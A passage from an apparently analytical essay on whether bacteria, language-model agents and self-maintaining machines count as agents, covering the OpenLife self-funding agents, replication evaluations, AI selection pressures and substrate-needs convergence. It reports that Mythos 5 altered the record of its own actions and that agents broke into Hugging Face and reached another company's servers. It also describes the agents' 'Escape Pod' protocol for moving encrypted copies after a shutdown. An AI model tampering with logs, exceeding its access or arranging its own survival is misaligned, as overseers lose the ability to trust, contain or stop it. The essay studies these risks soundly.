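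Chemotaxis fits the sceptics' view quite well. Once someone has explained the receptors, CheA, CheY and the methyl groups, it is hard to name a further prediction that follows from calling the cell an agent. Defenders can point out that researchers who think of organisms as agents built the 2010 simulation, which suggested new questions about how metabolism and movement interact. But the observations it reproduced came from ordinary laboratory work on bacteria, and one can describe the simulation entirely in terms of feedback.

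If the sceptics are right, calling bacteria agents does little harm but also little good. Their argument is weaker for language-model agents. Nobody can predict what such a system will do next by tracing the billions of numbers inside it, so knowing its goals may be the best way to predict its behaviour. Talk of goals would then be more useful for these systems than for bacteria, even though the life-based criterion counts only the bacteria as agents.

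### A bacterium and a language-model agent compared

Three dimensions look like good candidates for telling the two apart: how far ahead a system plans, how many kinds of environment it can cope with, and how easily a small change can give it a new target, which Flint calls retargetability.

| | Bacterium | Language-model agent repairing software |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | None. It compares the present with the last few seconds | It can write a plan of many steps and revise it |
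| Range of environments | Liquids in which useful chemicals form a gradient | Unfamiliar software, and whatever websites, servers and people its tools let it reach |
| Retargetability | Low. A new target usually takes a change in its genes | High. A new sentence in its instructions may be enough |

The language-model agent ranks higher on all three, so this comparison alone can't show which of them matters most. Simpler machines make it easier to consider them separately. A chess program may look many moves ahead, but it can't do anything away from the board. Anyone can change a thermostat's target by turning a dial, and doing so doesn't make it more dangerous. A system can therefore plan deeply or be easy to retarget and still be harmless.

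It is hard to think of a system that copes with a wide range of environments and is still easy to contain. Rats, for example, don't plan far ahead by human standards, and nobody can give them a new goal with a verbal instruction. But they get into almost any building and learn to avoid bait that has made them ill, so pest controllers have to keep changing their methods. The damage rats do is limited mainly by what they can do once they get in.

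The bacterium can't switch to another method when its usual one fails. A scientist can lure *E. coli* with a chemical it can't digest, and its receptors will keep treating the chemical as an attractant. Its method works only where the chemicals that attract it are also good for it. A language-model agent whose repair fails a test can read the error message, try something else, and look up how other programmers solved the problem. In July, Mythos 5 dealt with a person's suspicion by altering the record of its own actions.

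So the main difference between these systems is the range of environments they can operate in, especially if it includes environments that nobody prepared them for. This is close to what Kosoy meant by learning and to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call generality. Once the range is wide, planning and ease of retargeting matter more. A system that plans can prepare for precautions before people take them, and if a system is easy to retarget, someone who steals it can use it for their own goals.

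An evaluator can test a system's range without knowing whether it maintains itself, by putting it in surroundings that its designers didn't anticipate and seeing whether it still reaches its goal. But the result covers only the surroundings the evaluator thought of, and the OpenAI agents ended up on the servers of a company that was not part of their test.

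## Machines built to keep themselves running

In the spring of 2026, Masumori and colleagues' OpenLife project gave six language-model agents access to the ordinary internet and a budget to keep themselves running. The setup closely resembles the last of the six test cases, in which an agent's servers stop when its account is empty. Such an agent has to bring about outcomes to stay in operation, so it might meet both criteria.

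### Six agents and their budget

Each OpenLife agent is a language model surrounded by other software. The model remembers nothing between sessions. A timer starts each session, and the software gives the model files in which it has written how to act and who it takes itself to be. The agent can revise these files, so its changes affect how it acts in later sessions. Other programs store the agent's memories, suggest things it could do and use a language model to judge how its past actions turned out. Every call to the model costs money, and the researchers defined running out of money as death. They didn't assign the agents any task.

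Over about twelve weeks, the agents wrote essays, built websites and posted on social media, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music. They started with a fixed balance of $600, but none earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. No agent earned any income by itself until mid-June, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. That equalled eight hours of the allowance, which by then had come to more than $500.

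Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the software, which wasn't yet good enough at sustained work that nobody had assigned. They also say that agents have almost no way to earn money online, because websites require a phone number or a test that proves the user is human.

Besides paying, people created accounts, repaired failures and added software, often at the agents' request. A seventh agent helped change the code under human supervision. Early on, the timer woke sami every five minutes through the night, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it.

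The researchers also changed the agents' instructions. OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, a platform whose default instructions described the model as a personal assistant with no independent goals and told it not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. In late April, they removed that passage and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity then rose steeply. The researchers concede that they can't separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new description. A model told that it is alive may well write about staying alive, so OpenLife is weak evidence that language models have a drive to survive.

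### OpenLife and the conditions of 2009

*Defining Agency* sets three conditions, and the agents come closest to meeting the one that requires an agent to be an active source of its interactions. They wake without a message from anyone and choose which websites to use. They can also change how often they wake, which changes the conditions for their later actions.

The agents do less well on individuality. An agent that rewrites the files that will guide its next session helps to rebuild itself, but outside companies train and run most of the models, and the files would stay on the disk even if the agent never touched them again. The researchers found that the agents' unprompted writing became easier to tell apart over time, although they still sounded alike in conversation. This is individuality in a different sense, because a distinctive writing style doesn't show that an agent maintains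 a boundary.

Rafiee and Sutton's distinction gives a mixed result on norms. The agents evaluate their own behaviour, since they revise their written policies based on what happened, but it is doubtful whether the criteria are their own. The researchers set the budget, decided that an empty account meant death, and changed the arrangement when the agents couldn't cover their costs.

The allowance alone shouldn't disqualify the agents, because a zoo lion still needs the meat that its keeper provides. But the lion needs meat because of its body, while an OpenLife agent needs dollars because of a price list and a software rule that the researchers could delete. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that the agents have organizational closure or are autopoietic. The metabolic version of the life-based criterion clearly excludes them, and they are at best a partial case under the substrate-neutral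 version.

### Whether running out of money is like dying

An OpenLife agent stops when its account is empty. Unlike a bacterium that has starved to death, it can start again with its memories intact if somebody tops up the account a month later.

This contrast needs qualifying, because biologists keep bacteria in freezers for years and then revive them. A frozen bacterium maintains nothing, yet few people would deny that bacteria are precarious. It is better to compare what happens without special care. At room temperature, a bacterium has to keep working or fall apart, while a stopped program stays intact without a freezer.

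An AI system's hardware will eventually wear out. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, point out that AI systems, like all physical systems, need energy and a way to get rid of waste. But the program neither gets the energy nor removes the waste itself, and a copy on a new disk works as well as the original.

So a budget makes the agent's activity precarious but leaves its stored memories largely unaffected. One could reply that the activity is the real system and ends when the money runs out. Even then, the budget mostly imitates precariousness. The agent could spend a year in storage and lose nothing, which makes it less precarious than the robot habits that Egbert and Barandiaran simulated.

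The lack of decay isn't reassuring, because it makes programs hard to get rid of. Anyone who has a stopped program's files, including a thief, can restart it, whereas a dead bacterium stays dead. The OpenLife agents built a scheme for recovering from such a stop, which they called the Escape Pod protocol. If one agent's host machine dies, the others confirm the death by consensus, and an encrypted copy may then move elsewhere. The agents have this option because they fall short of the life-based criterion.

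### Bodies that can be damaged

An engineer who wanted more than an imitation could build a machine that really can break down, as the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They noted that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals those are. In their view, an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself.

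These machines are modeled on *homeostasis*, the process by which organisms keep conditions such as body temperature within the limits they need to survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, the robot would sense threats to its existence and have to develop feelings to guide it away from them. Soft robotics, which builds machines out of flexible materials, could give it a body that is easier to harm and better at sensing harm.

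Very simple machines already maintain themselves in a limited way. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) treats a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as restoring homeostasis when it returns to its charger. The Roomba keeps its battery charge within limits, although it can't replace a worn brush. It also shows that self-maintenance poses little danger in a machine that can't do much else.

Unlike the coffee robot, a strong and capable robot whose highest goal was its own survival would always have a reason to protect itself, and promising a replacement would not remove that reason.

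Some researchers hope that vulnerability will have the opposite effect. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), which cites Man and Damasio, links having a body to caring. A robot that can be damaged might well find it easier to work out what would hurt a person, but it could use that knowledge to cause harm, as a torturer does. For the robot to care, the person's condition would have to affect what the robot is trying to do, and a designer would have to build in that connection or find a way for the robot to learn it. The robot's safety would then depend mainly on how robust that connection was.

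### A measure of information that helps a system persist

If self-maintenance comes in degrees, it would help to be able to measure it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose counting a system's information about its surroundings as meaningful to the system only if it helps the system to go on existing. The calculation has four steps:

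1. Choose a system, its surroundings and a period of time.
2. Work out how *viable* the system is at the end of the period. Viability is the negative of the system's entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the state it will be in.
3. Go back to the start, scramble the match between the system and its surroundings, and run the same period again.
4. Subtract the second viability from the first. The result is the value of the information.

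A bird that remembers where it hid food in a forest is more likely to starve if someone moves it to a random forest, because its memories no longer match its surroundings. The information in those memories therefore has a high value to the bird. Rocks last just as long if someone swaps them between fields, so the information a rock's state carries about its field has almost no value to the rock.

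Suppose an animal must end the year either alive or dead. If its chance of survival is p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p):

- with the information, survival is 90% and the entropy is 0.47 bits;
- with the information scrambled, survival is 60% and the entropy is 0.97 bits;
- the value of the information is 0.97 − 0.47 = 0.50 bits.

This version is too simple. If scrambling cut survival to 10%, the entropy would be 0.47 bits, the same as at 90%, and the information would look worthless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid the problem by adding the entropy within each state. There are vastly more ways for a body to fall apart than to be alive, so death has far more internal entropy. If it has 20 bits more, the totals are 2.47 bits at 90% survival, 8.97 at 60% and 18.47 at 10%, so the information's value rises with the number of lives it saves, as it should.

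They also measure how much of a system's information is meaningful. In their simulation, food appears in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle with 2.32 bits of information, enough to know exactly where the food is. But the agent can eat anything within one place of where it stands, so it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places, and only 1.37 bits affect its survival. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) reports a similar result for simulated foragers. Making their sensors somewhat worse had little effect, but below a certain threshold every lost bit shortened their lives.

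Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more meaningful information a physical system has, the more it is an autonomous agent. This turns the life-based idea of agency into a scale that applies in principle to machines.

The entropy measure fits software badly, however. Suppose an OpenLife agent has stored which website will pay for its work. If someone scrambles that information, the agent runs out of money and stops, but its files stay in order on the disk. If the files are the system, its entropy hasn't gone up, so by this measure the information had no value. Switching the agent off might even count as an improvement, since a stopped program stays in one state and a running one keeps changing.

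Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other definitions of viability, so one could define it as the probability that the program is still running. With the survival figures above, the information would then be worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. But this assumes that, for a program, existing means running. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist supplies the definition, but reply that a good one would apply to every physical system and that nearly any goal pursued over time requires the system to survive.

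Some of the exceptions are weapons. An example would be an armed drone that dives into its target if it finds one and otherwise flies home. Accurate information about the target leads the drone to destroy itself, so the measure gives that information a negative value, just as it would for information about food in a mutant bacterium that swims away from food. But for the safety of the people below, it is the most important information the drone has.

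### What a need for income adds

Two equally capable language-model agents with the same tools can differ in how they are funded. One runs on servers that someone else pays for, repairs a piece of software, and stops when the tests pass. The other sells repairs to pay for its own servers. After each job it still has future bills to pay, so staying in operation always has some value for it, and money is useful to it whatever it is working on.

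An operator who knew this could take useful precautions, such as watching the second agent's payments and checking how it finds customers, so self-maintenance is safety-relevant in this case. But an agent that did not maintain itself, and whose owner told it to make as much money as possible, would need much the same precautions. Most of the extra danger seems to come from having a goal that is never finished.

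Masumori and colleagues argue that a need to survive might make agents safer. An OpenLife agent depends on budgets, websites, human supervisors and other agents, so it has some reason to remain acceptable to them. The researchers have not seen the agents try to seize resources, escalate conflicts or escape containment, although they note that people monitor the agents and can halt any of them. The argument holds for a shopkeeper who needs repeat customers. It is less convincing for a swindler, who also depends on other people's money but can always find new victims. A self-funding agent might resemble either one, depending on whether honest work paid better.

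More tellingly, the models were markedly worse at finding and solving problems that would help them survive than at solving problems they were given. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a score and had no running costs to cover, and they did far more damage than the six that were supposed to earn enough to cover theirs. The two groups had different models, tools and supervision, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that self-maintenance is not what makes current systems formidable.

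### Selection among AI systems

Self-preserving machines might also appear without anyone intending to build them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection acts on any systems that vary and compete, including AI systems. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power.

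Suppose two programs do a firm's accounts equally well, but one stores the records in a form that no other program can read. Firms that want to replace it can't afford to. After ten years, it is in far more offices than its rival, even though nobody wanted that feature and the program isn't aware that it is surviving. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait like this "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to understand.

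This argument doesn't depend on the assumptions about reasoning that underlie instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls contested in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). It also doesn't require the individual program to maintain itself. The accounting program spreads because people install it.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that selection can be more or less Darwinian. No one directs evolution in the wild, whereas people choose which AI systems to build and copy. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry says AI development is more like dog breeding, in which people selected for friendliness and obedience. He thinks even fierce competition between developers is unlikely to make AI selfish, since customers want helpful products.

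The comparison is a good one, but it isn't entirely comforting, because breeders get other traits along with the ones they select for. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe. Developers select for what they can measure, such as sales and test scores, and a program can do well on both and still have hidden faults.

Domestication also lasts only as long as people control the breeding. Pigs that escape from farms can live and breed on their own, and after some generations they are no longer tame. A program that people have to pay for disappears when they stop wanting it, but one that could cover its own running costs and copy itself could spread even if everybody wanted it gone. Self-maintenance would matter here because people would no longer decide which systems survive.

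### How close current models are to copying themselves

The AI Security Institute tests models on tasks that a system would need to perform to replicate itself. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The tasks are simplified versions of what a model would have to do in the real world, and the AI Security Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. They would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and each succeeded 60% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only about 13% of the time, even if no one tried to stop it. The institute also says that a model that passed every task might still fail to replicate from start to finish.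 At the time of the report, it had no evidence that models tried to replicate spontaneously.

Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the institute was measuring an ability, and OpenLife suggests that being able to complete assigned tasks doesn't automatically make a model able to survive unaided. A program could also be very hard to stop without being able to support itself for long, for example if it copied itself just once to finish a job that its operators had cancelled.

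### Machines that make their own parts

A program that rented servers would still depend on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have argued that machines that could do all of this for themselves would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Their theory, which *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarizes, goes roughly like this:

1. A self-sufficient population of machines would produce and replace its own parts.
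2. The parts would vary, and their effects on the world would feed back on the machines in ways that nobody intended.
3. Variants whose effects helped them to last or spread would become more common.
4. Hardware does best in conditions that differ from those that living things need.
5. No system could exert enough control to hold this process back indefinitely.
6. So the machines would gradually change the planet to suit their hardware, whatever goals they began with.

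Water and oxygen illustrate the fourth step. People need both, but together they corrode metal. The machines would drift toward whatever helped them persist, without having to hate anyone or plan anything, so the theory applies even to machines that meet the strict, metabolic version of the life-based criterion. If the theory is right, self-maintenance is the hazard, and building in good intentions at the start wouldn't help.

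The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo's account of the theory, accepts that the argument is plausible but doubts that the drift would happen on a timescale that matters. Anything possible will happen given infinite time, the reader argues, but that doesn't show that the drift would happen before the universe runs down. The reader adds that the theory seems to assume an incompetent superintelligence, one that doesn't devote enough effort to spotting and correcting unwanted changes.

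Living bodies support the objection. Cells in a whale vary and compete, and a cell that escapes control can become a cancer, yet some whales live for more than a century. Machines could also compare each copy of their software with the original, bit by bit. A defender of the theory can answer that much of the variation would come from wear and from interactions with an unpredictable world, where there is no original to check against. Whales do die, too. But the claim that control will eventually fail is much weaker than the claim that it will fail within a million years, and the theory needs something like the stronger claim to justify its conclusion that the only way to be safe is never to build such machines.

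Petillo doesn't take a position in his account on whether the theory is true, although he became less sceptical as he learned more about it. Nothing like a self-sufficient population of machines exists, and the most independent agents in OpenLife couldn't cover a day's running costs.
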